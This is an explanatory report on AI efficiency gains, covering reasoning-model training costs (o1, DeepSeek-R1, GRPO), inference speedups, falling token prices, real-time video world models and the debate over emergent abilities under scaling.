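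Repeated attempts also improved results. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83.3%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000.

OpenAI did not publish the cost of training o1. DeepSeek published much more about its reasoning models in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers to produce a model called R1-Zero. A program rewarded correct answers in the right format and gave no guidance on how to reason. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

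R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it quickly reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the easier levels. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the course of training.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, using example answers as well as reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as the December 2024 version of o1. It solved 61.8% of problems from other 2024 mathematics contests, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

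### Sixteen attempts at every problem

DeepSeek trained both models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In simplified form, one round works like this:

1. The model writes 16 complete answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward *r*, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, using the 16 rewards.
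4. An update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves computation.

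If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, which was R1-Zero's AIME score before training, at least one of its 16 answers will be right 93% of the time. With a 1% chance, that falls to 15%, and the model would need about 270 answers per problem to get back to 93%. A weak base model therefore makes reinforcement learning much more expensive, though cheap inference can partly compensate.

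DeepSeek's settings allow a rough estimate of the total number of tokens. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem:

10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million rollouts

If each rollout averaged 8,000 tokens, the run generated about 43 billion tokens. The table shows what those tokens would have cost at two dates, based on Epoch AI's data on what companies charged for their models.

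| | GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $37.50 | $0.48 |
| 43 billion tokens | $1.6 million | $20,000 |

These prices blend input tokens with output tokens, which cost more. Rollouts consist almost entirely of output, so at GPT-4's output price of $60 the 2023 bill would have been about $2.6 million.

The real run took 198 hours on 512 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is ten times the lower estimate, partly because it also covers updating the model's parameters. Training R1 cost another $82,000 and preparing its example answers cost $10,000, for a total of $294,000. That total excludes earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning added about 5% to the $5.6 million cost of training the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

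### Getting more tokens from the same chips

Shrinking the KV cache and storing weights in fewer bits both make tokens cheaper to generate. Three other methods use the chips more efficiently without changing the model, and a fourth replaces the model with a smaller one.

A simple system that serves users in batches must finish one whole batch before starting the next. If four responses run to 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, the batch takes 10,000 steps, and the chip generates only 16,000 of the 40,000 tokens it could have, or 40%. Orca, a system that Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues described in 2022, uses continuous batching, which checks after every token whether a response has finished and gives its place in the batch to a waiting request. This matters a lot for reasoning models because their responses vary so widely in length.

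**PagedAttention.** Each response also needs memory for its KV cache. Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch per response, large enough for the longest response allowed. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, an 8,000-token response would leave about three quarters of that space empty. In 2023 Woosuk Kwon and colleagues found that existing systems used only 20 to 38% of their cache memory to store tokens. Their method, PagedAttention, divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, that can be stored anywhere in memory. A table records where each block is, much as an operating system tracks a program's memory. At most 15 token slots per response go unused, so more responses fit in a batch.

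vLLM, software by Kwon and colleagues, served two to four times as many requests as earlier systems with the same delay. It also lets several answers to one prompt share the memory blocks that hold the prompt, which is useful when a training program generates 16 rollouts for each problem.

A large model normally needs a full pass through its layers for each new token. In **speculative decoding**, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it probability *q*, the program accepts the guess with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). For example, it accepts a token with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.6 half the time. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. The resulting text has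 exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone.

If each guess has an independent 80% chance of acceptance and the draft model makes four guesses, the large model produces on average this many tokens per pass:

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4

Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google proposed speculative decoding in 2022 and measured speedups of two to three times. It uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps most with small batches. It shortens the wait for a single user more than it reduces the cost of generating millions of rollouts.

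In distillation, developers train a small model on a large model's outputs. An early example was DistilBERT, a small version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Distillation still requires a large model that has already been trained.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with R1-style answers, to train six smaller models. One of them, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to that base model, it reached only 47%. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, about a tenth of the estimated total for R1-Zero's rollouts.

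### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that could match a given score on one of six tests. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold per year. The fastest declines happened in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

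A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because newer models may write more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the price of running a whole test, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold per year.

Gundlach and colleagues also separated the price decline into three parts. They assumed that open-weight models are sold at little profit because any company can host them, so they attributed those models' slower price decline to technology. Then they divided out a 30% yearly fall in the price of computing. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold per year, to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

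| Test | Total price decline per year | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 3.2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× | 2.5× |

The three factors multiply to give the total. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the decline on the science questions and just under half on the mathematics problems.

These estimates are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the algorithmic part on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also covers only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. Across all open-weight models, the estimate after adjusting for hardware is 0.85, which means no progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had other goals, such as speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still gives the threefold figure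 half the weight in a combined estimate of efficiency progress.

Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Within the cheapest class of models, the price halved every 1.1 years. The price of reaching a fixed score fell much faster, because the models in each class also got better.

Newer models can also reach the same result with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, gives an example from a set of university-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million.

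Developers have spent these savings on harder problems. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold per year, while the price of reaching any given score fell.

### A cheaper attention design

The Chinese company MiniMax chose a mostly linear attention design partly to reduce the computation needed for long reasoning. MiniMax-M1, released in June 2025, uses the same design as MiniMax-Text-01, which avoids most of the quadratic growth in computation that full attention requires as text gets longer. MiniMax estimated that M1 needs about a quarter of the arithmetic that DeepSeek-R1 would need to generate 100,000 tokens.

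The reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost about $535,000 to rent. MiniMax released two versions, one that could generate up to 40,000 tokens and one up to 80,000. They scored 83.3% and 86.0% on the 2024 AIME, so doubling the limit added 2.7 points.

Models could reason at length without linear attention. An updated R1, released a month before M1, scored 91.4% with DeepSeek's original attention design. MiniMax returned to full attention in its next model, M2, after finding that the designs that used less compute did worse on complex multi-step reasoning.

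### Did reasoning models have to wait for cheap tokens?

Context length is the best candidate for a real threshold for long chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-3's 2,048-token window could hold a short chain of thought, but not one of R1's. Even GPT-4's standard window of 8,192 tokens was shorter than R1's average chain on contest problems. Length limits also mattered during R1-Zero's training, where accuracy and response length jumped after DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Still, GPT-4 launched with a 32,768-token version that charged twice the standard price for output, so windows long enough for most of R1's reasoning existed a year and a half before o1.

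Lower prices seem less essential to long reasoning, because customers were willing to pay for it at GPT-4's original price per token. GPT-4 launched at $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI charged the same price for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and billed users for the hidden chain of thought. At that price, 8,793 tokens of reasoning cost about 53 cents.

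OpenAI may have been able to generate o1-preview's tokens for much less than it charged. GPT-4o, which was probably o1's base model, sold for $10 per million output tokens at the time. However, long responses take up more memory, so each chip can serve fewer users at once.

OpenAI's o3 could solve abstract visual puzzles well before this was affordable. In December 2024 it was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. On its most expensive setting, o3 scored 87.5%, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate cost about $3,000 per puzzle. It scored 75.7% with 172 times less compute, so most of its gain over GPT-4o did not require the most expensive setting.

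The o3 result concerns only the cost of answers, and training might still have needed cheap rollouts. But even at GPT-4's output price, the R1-Zero run would have cost about $2.6 million, less than the $4.6 million estimated for training GPT-3 in 2020. A large laboratory could have afforded that in 2023, and it would have paid only its own costs, not the list price.

Research takes many runs, though. By the estimates in the earlier table, a hundred runs of that size would have cost $160 million at GPT-4's blended price and $2 million at DeepSeek-V3's. Cheap tokens let more companies try, and they gave researchers many more chances to find a training method that worked, as GPUs did for AlexNet.

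### Better base models and new training methods

Cheap tokens alone would not have produced o1's results. In OpenAI's tests, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer. GPT-4o gained little from extra tokens because OpenAI had not trained it to use them well.

The base model also mattered. Reinforcement learning took DeepSeek-V3's base version to 77.9% on AIME but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 47%. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that base models already have a great deal of potential for reasoning. They think unlocking it requires hard problems, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computation for reinforcement learning. Of these, cheaper inference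 helps only with the computation.

In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the role of spending also appears to depend on the task. Among the most cost-effective models, adjusting for the price of running the test removed about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but only about 15% of the progress on the mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of each answer. After about three months, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the mathematics test could match the performance of an earlier one that cost $1.

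### Comparing reasoning with more pretraining

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much reasoning training improved models overall. It uses a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for models without reasoning training to estimate how many times more pretraining compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model's score. This multiple, called the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 for o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, within a range of 1 to 100.

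Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from that of longer answers for Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run with or without extended reasoning, and they assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The two effects contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean roughly threefold from each. Extended reasoning multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20, which made each answer much more expensive.

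Ho and Berg call these estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to compare, had to guess which base model some reasoning models used, and could not separate out other improvements made at the same time. The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the tests they examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

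If the central estimate is right, a developer could have reached o1's scores on these tests by pretraining a conventional model with about ten times the compute. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of the models studied. It therefore took far less compute than the extra pretraining would have, but the resulting model uses more compute for every answer.

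## Image and video generation fast enough to interact with

A generated world that someone moves through in real time has to keep up with them, whereas a reasoning model can take minutes over an answer without making it worse. At 24 frames per second, a video model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. A model that took ten seconds per frame could produce a minute of the same video in four hours, but nobody could steer it live.

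A model can generate video at full frame rate and still respond slowly to a player's input. Suppose it generates video in half-second chunks of 12 frames. It keeps up with 24 frames per second if it finishes each chunk in half a second. But if the player presses a key just after the model starts a chunk, the picture may not respond until the next chunk, up to a second after the key press.

### Why diffusion is slow

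Most image and video generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove a little of it. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps can't run at the same time. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a leading model that used between 25 and 1,000 steps and needed about five days on one A100 to make 50,000 images, or 8.6 seconds per image. That is about 200 times too slow for live video.

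A developer can make each step do less work or use fewer steps.

### Working on a compressed image

Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation in each step with latent diffusion. They trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder restores it. The diffusion model works only on the compressed version, and the decoder runs once at the end. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, the encoder turns each patch of 8 by 8 pixels into 4 numbers. This reduces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, or 48 times fewer.

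The measured speedup was much smaller. Rombach and colleagues compared the two approaches on filling in missing parts of photographs, with milder compression that shrank each side of the image by a factor of 4. With the same number of parameters, the latent model generated 3.7 times as many images per second at 256 by 256 pixels and 4.9 times as many at 512 by 512.

It also produced better images after the same number of passes through the training data. Its FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 15.2, compared with 24.7 for the pixel model. Rombach and colleagues argue that a pixel model uses much of its computation on details people can barely see. But when they shrank each side of the image by a factor of 32, the autoencoder lost too much information and quality soon stopped improving during training.

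### Fewer steps

Distillation, which also produces small language models, can instead teach a student network to reach the teacher's result in fewer steps. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, use two forms of it. The first, consistency distillation, takes two neighbouring points on the teacher's path from noise to image and trains the student, G, to predict the same result from both:

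G(x_t, t) ≈ G(x_{t−Δt}, t − Δt)

Here x_t is the image at noise level t. If the predictions agree for every neighbouring pair, they agree along the whole path, so the student can jump most of the way in one step. In practice the predictions don't match perfectly, and the images lose some quality. Gao and colleagues therefore add distribution matching, which estimates how the student's output differs statistically from real video and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. Adversarial distillation, which Axel Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI introduced in 2023, has a similar aim. It trains the student to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

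*AlayaWorld* (2026), a report on an interactive video model, describes a combination of such methods that cut about 30 steps per chunk to 4.

The effect on speed and quality is easiest to see in GameNGen, a version of Stable Diffusion that Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues retrained to imitate the 1993 video game DOOM (*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, 2024). On one of Google's TPU-v5 chips, each denoising step takes 10 milliseconds and decoding the frame takes another 10. The table combines those timings with the paper's measurements of PSNR, which is higher when a predicted frame is closer to the real one.

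| Denoising steps | PSNR | Time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 20 ms | 50 |
| 1, after distillation | 31.1 | 20 ms | 50 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 30 ms | 33 |
| 4 | 32.6 | 50 ms | 20 |
| 16 | 32.4 | 170 ms | 6 |
| 64 | 32.2 | 650 ms | 1.5 |

Distillation recovered most of what the one-step model had lost, but it still scored 1.5 points below the four-step version, which means roughly 40% more squared error. Valevski and colleagues chose four steps without distillation because more steps brought no improvement. They suspect that four steps were enough because all the images come from one game and the previous frames largely determine the next. A model that generates a landscape from a sentence has less information to work from, so it probably gains more from distillation.

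Unlike FlashAttention, these methods change the output. The autoencoder discards detail, and a distilled student is a different network from its teacher. In GameNGen, Stable Diffusion's original decoder garbled small details, especially in the bar showing the player's health and ammunition, so Valevski and colleagues retrained it on frames from the game.

### Worlds that respond

GameNGen produces 320 by 240 pixel images. Ten people watched short clips of its output next to clips of the real game and picked out the real one 58 to 60% of the time. With clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they did no better than guessing. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell the two apart within seconds.

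GameNGen can imitate only the game it was trained on. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt, and each frame has 12 times as many pixels as GameNGen's. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes the system as the company's first world model with real-time interaction. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions.

Its successor came out in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes more realistic worlds with sound, which users can change by typing as they explore. 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Google's documentation, puts the response to a key press at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast network. That is 5 to 12 frames, which is probably fine for walking around but slow for an action game. Controls stutter noticeably when the network round trip exceeds 150 milliseconds,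 and a faster model can't remove that delay.

LingBot-World 2.0, the open model that Gao and colleagues built at the company Robbyant, has the longest documented session and a higher frame rate.

| System | Resolution | Frames per second | Hardware | How long it holds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen (2024) | 320 × 240 | 20 | One TPU-v5 | Many minutes, with about 3 seconds of memory |
| Genie 3 (2025) | 720p | 24 | Not published | A few minutes, with up to 1 minute of memory |
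| Genie 4 (2026) | 720p | 24 | Not published | Best for 45 to 90 seconds, with a 120-second limit |
| LingBot-World 2.0 (2026) | 720p | 60 | Several GPUs | Over an hour, but it forgets places |

The main model generates fewer than 60 frames per second, and a separate program inserts frames between them to reach that rate. The evidence for the one-hour figure is a single session that the developers judged by eye. For resolution alone, *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026) reports 4K video at 24 frames per second, which users steer by changing the text prompt.

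A system that meets the time limit can still be expensive. Google charges developers about $6.05 per minute for Genie 4, or $363 for an hour of video.

### Frames in order, actions and memory

Valevski and colleagues write that simulating an interactive world is "more than just very fast video generation". An ordinary video model can work on all the frames of a clip together, so the first frame may depend on the last. That is impossible when the player hasn't yet decided what to do. An interactive model has to generate each frame, x_t, from the earlier frames and the actions so far:

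p(x₁, …, x_T | a₁, …, a_T) = Π p(x_t | x_{<t}, a_{≤t})

The product runs over all the frames, and a_{≤t} stands for every action up to and including the current one.

A model that generates frames in order builds on its own mistakes. Without a correction, GameNGen's picture deteriorated after 10 to 20 frames, or less than a second. Valevski and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier frames during training and giving the model the noise level as an input, so that it learned to correct flawed frames. Gao and colleagues apply distribution matching to long videos generated by the student, which trains it on the kinds of errors it makes in use.

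The model also needs examples of actions and their effects, which most video lacks. For GameNGen, researchers recorded the screen and key presses of a program as it learned to play DOOM by reinforcement learning, then trained the model on 70 million examples from these recordings. LingBot-World 2.0 learned partly from games and other computer-generated scenes, where the software can record every action exactly.

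Memory is still the weakest part of these models. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, created a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. GameNGen has access to only its last 64 frames. It can track health and ammunition for longer because the numbers are on the screen, but it has to infer whether the player has already defeated the enemies in a room. LingBot-World 2.0 produces sharp video for an hour, but if the player returns to a place that has left its context window, it usually generates a new version of that place.

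A longer memory makes the time limit harder to meet. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3 must take a growing history into account several times per second. With a fixed 42 milliseconds per frame, time spent rereading old frames leaves less for drawing the new one. LingBot-World 2.0 saves time by discarding the parts of its KV cache that seem least relevant, but this can lose information about something the player will return to.

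*Programmable World Model* (2026) describes a system that keeps an explicit record of the world's state and uses a video model mainly to draw it. This made the world's state much more consistent. It also brings back part of a conventional game engine, which stores where everything is.

### Could a slow model already do this?

Speed arguably makes a product pleasant to use without giving the model any new ability. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) introduces WHAM-RT, a version of the 2025 model WHAM that is more than 79 times as fast and reaches 17 frames per second, with a limited loss of quality. WHAM could already generate long gameplay videos with complex interactions. At one seventy-ninth of WHAM-RT's speed, a frame takes about 4.6 seconds. If a player were willing to wait that long after every key press, WHAM would show the consequences at least as well as the faster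 model.

Responding to actions as they happen is itself a task, and WHAM fails at it. Similarly, someone who needs a day to produce a perfect translation can't interpret a live conversation. Responding in real time fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of a capability if a time limit counts as one of the conditions.

The case for a minimum frame rate is convincing when a person is at the controls, because people can't slow down to match the model, but it is weaker when the user is a program. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed SIMA, Google DeepMind's software agent for virtual worlds, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals. Such an agent can pause until the next frame arrives, so a slower model could have given it the same experience. For training agents, then, a faster model lets a developer run more attempts, but no particular frame rate is required.

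Even for human players, there were other ways to get below the limit besides these two savings. Neural networks had imitated simple games since at least 2018, though Valevski and colleagues judge most earlier systems to be limited in complexity, speed, stability or image quality. Faster hardware would also have helped. GameNGen would take 330 milliseconds per frame with 32 denoising steps, so a chip about eight times as fast could run it at 24 frames per second. Developers can also split the work within each step among several chips, as Gao and colleagues do, although the steps still have to run in order.

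## When a constant-factor speedup changes what is possible

In each of the eight cases, what followed also depended on something other than the saving, and each had at least one other route.

| Innovation | What improved | Limit it eased | What followed | What else it needed | Another route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on GPUs | Training speed, about 3 to 70 times | Time per experiment | AlexNet's lead on ImageNet | Labelled photographs, ReLUs, dropout | CPU clusters, or a few years' wait |
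| Transformer | Compute for the same loss, 8 to 29 times less than an LSTM in small tests | Steps in order during training | Very large language models | Much larger training runs | Recurrent networks that train in parallel |
| Fewer bits per number | Weights a quarter of the size at 4 bits instead of 16 | Memory of one device | A 26-billion-parameter model on a laptop | Methods for handling outliers | A machine with more memory |
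| Mixture of experts | Training compute, 2 to 4 times less | Training budget | DeepSeek-V3 in under two months on 2,048 GPUs | Even loads, fast links between chips | A dense model with more GPU time |
| FlashAttention | Attention a few times faster, with far less memory | Memory of one GPU | Better-than-chance scores on Path-X | Training on smaller images first | Rabe and Staats's slower method |
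| Longer context | KV cache 8 times smaller with grouped queries | Memory per user | Learning from a whole book in the prompt | Methods for unfamiliar positions | Further training, or search tools |
| Cheaper inference | Price per token, almost 80 times lower in 21 months | Research budget | Long chain-of-thought reasoning | A strong base model, checkable problems | A larger budget |
| Fast video | About 30 denoising steps cut to 4 | Delay per frame | Worlds that respond to a player | Recorded actions, correction of errors | Faster chips |

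The size of an efficiency gain is a poor guide to what it makes possible. Shrinking Inkling 2 Mini by a factor of only 2.6 was enough to fit it on a laptop, but reasoning models probably did not depend on the almost 80-fold fall in token prices.

### How far a speedup reaches

If a job's running time grows as n^k, where n is the size of the problem, a program that runs s times as fast can handle a problem s^(1/k) times as large in the same time. For attention, k is 2, so a fourfold speedup doubles the length of text a model can process in the same time.

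Similarly, doubling a language model's size quadruples its training compute if developers keep the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters. A fourfold efficiency gain therefore lets them train a model twice as large with the same compute.

A constant-factor speedup helps much less when the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A program that tries every setting of *n* on-off switches must check 2ⁿ combinations. Making it *s* times faster lets it handle log₂ *s* more switches in the same time, regardless of *n*. That is two more for a fourfold speedup and about ten more for a thousandfold one. Similarly, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of compute.

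The loss of a language model also responds slowly to extra compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this curve to transformers whose size suited the compute available:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

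| Relationship | Effect of a 4-fold speedup | Effect of a 100-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Cost grows as n | n is 4 times as large | n is 100 times as large |
| Cost grows as n² | n is 2 times as large | n is 10 times as large |
| Cost grows as n³ | n is 1.6 times as large | n is 4.6 times as large |
| Cost grows as 2ⁿ | n rises by 2 | n rises by 6.6 |
| Loss falls as C^(−0.05) | Loss falls by 7% | Loss falls by 21% |

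Lower loss matters because of the abilities that come with it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of data have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes or designs differ. The relationship is noisy and varies a lot between tasks, but where it holds, a more efficient training method produces the same abilities with less compute.

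### Removing a memory ceiling

These rules don't apply to memory limits, because a program that runs out of memory produces no result, however fast it runs. Based on the memory use that Dao and colleagues measured, one layer of standard attention processing 16 texts at once would fill a 40-gigabyte GPU when each text reached about 6,300 tokens. Making the same code a hundred times as fast would not raise that limit.

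FlashAttention would fill the same GPU's memory at almost 200,000 tokens, about 31 times the length standard attention could reach. At that length, one forward and backward pass would take over a minute, so time would become the limit and the square-root rule would apply again.

Doubling a chip's memory to 80 gigabytes would double the length of text FlashAttention can process, but standard attention could process texts only 41% longer because its memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

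### Why being close to the limit matters

A job that takes time T needs a speedup of T/L to finish within a time limit L. With four denoising steps per frame, GameNGen would need a 1.2× speedup to reach 24 frames per second. With 64 steps it would need almost 16×, and with one step it is already fast enough.

A test with a pass mark works the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of scale, while the test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points and the pass mark is 60. A model with 57 points needs a fourfold efficiency gain to pass, while one with 40 points needs a 10,000-fold gain.

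A modest speedup can therefore change the outcome when a task is all-or-nothing and the system is already near the limit. Once a system is well past that limit, it can already do the task, and further speedups don't unlock it. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress there makes little difference.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

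Researchers have argued about similar jumps in language models since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOPs.

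If such a threshold exists, an efficiency gain lowers the compute needed to reach it. A developer with 10²² FLOPs of compute could reach GPT-3's arithmetic threshold with a twofold gain, while one with 10²¹ would need a twentyfold gain. Wei and colleagues also cautioned that better data might lower these thresholds.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A test that accepts only exact answers makes steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability *p* and the errors are independent. It then gets a whole L-digit answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 60% to 80% to 90% raises the share of fully correct answers from 8% to 33% to 59%.

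"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers showed that performance improved smoothly with model size, and adding test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One accepted only exact answers, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

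Even with all-or-nothing scoring, more compute doesn't always raise scores sharply. If the loss on an arithmetic task fell as slowly as the average loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured, ten times as much compute would raise the share of fully correct answers only from 10% to 13%, or from 1% to 1.7%. GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose much faster, so its loss on arithmetic must have fallen much faster than its average loss on ordinary text.

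Later experiments found jumps that remained under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Both accuracy and the probability the models assigned to the correct answer began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits parts of both views. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random starting conditions. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with models that had learned to handle longer numbers in one and models that had not in the other. The share that succeeded rose gradually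 with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump even though the probability of success had changed gradually.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure of error. They also found that no model below a certain size succeeded, but this size was well below the one at which most models succeeded.

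The cause may lie in how transformers learn attention patterns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times. In one test, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, but on average earlier in larger models. When the researchers copied attention patterns from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability.

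These experiments used small models and simple tasks, so their results may not apply to the largest systems. If the explanation carries over, an efficiency gain that allows a larger model or longer training raises the chance that the model learns a skill, but doesn't guarantee it at any particular budget. Predicting the result is still difficult even with carefully chosen scores, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

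### When money can replace efficiency

A richer developer could often have bought more hardware instead of using a more efficient method. This works best for total training compute, where doubling the budget has about the same effect as doubling efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best use of ten times as much compute is to train a model 5.4 times as large, with batches 1.7 times as large and only 7% more training steps. Developers can spread larger models and batches over more chips, but they have to run the steps in order. Later scaling rules call for more training data, which means even larger batches or more steps.

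When total compute is the constraint, efficiency therefore mainly affects who reaches a capability and when. Pilz and colleagues argue that even if everyone gets the same efficiency gain, the biggest spenders still tend to reach new capabilities first.

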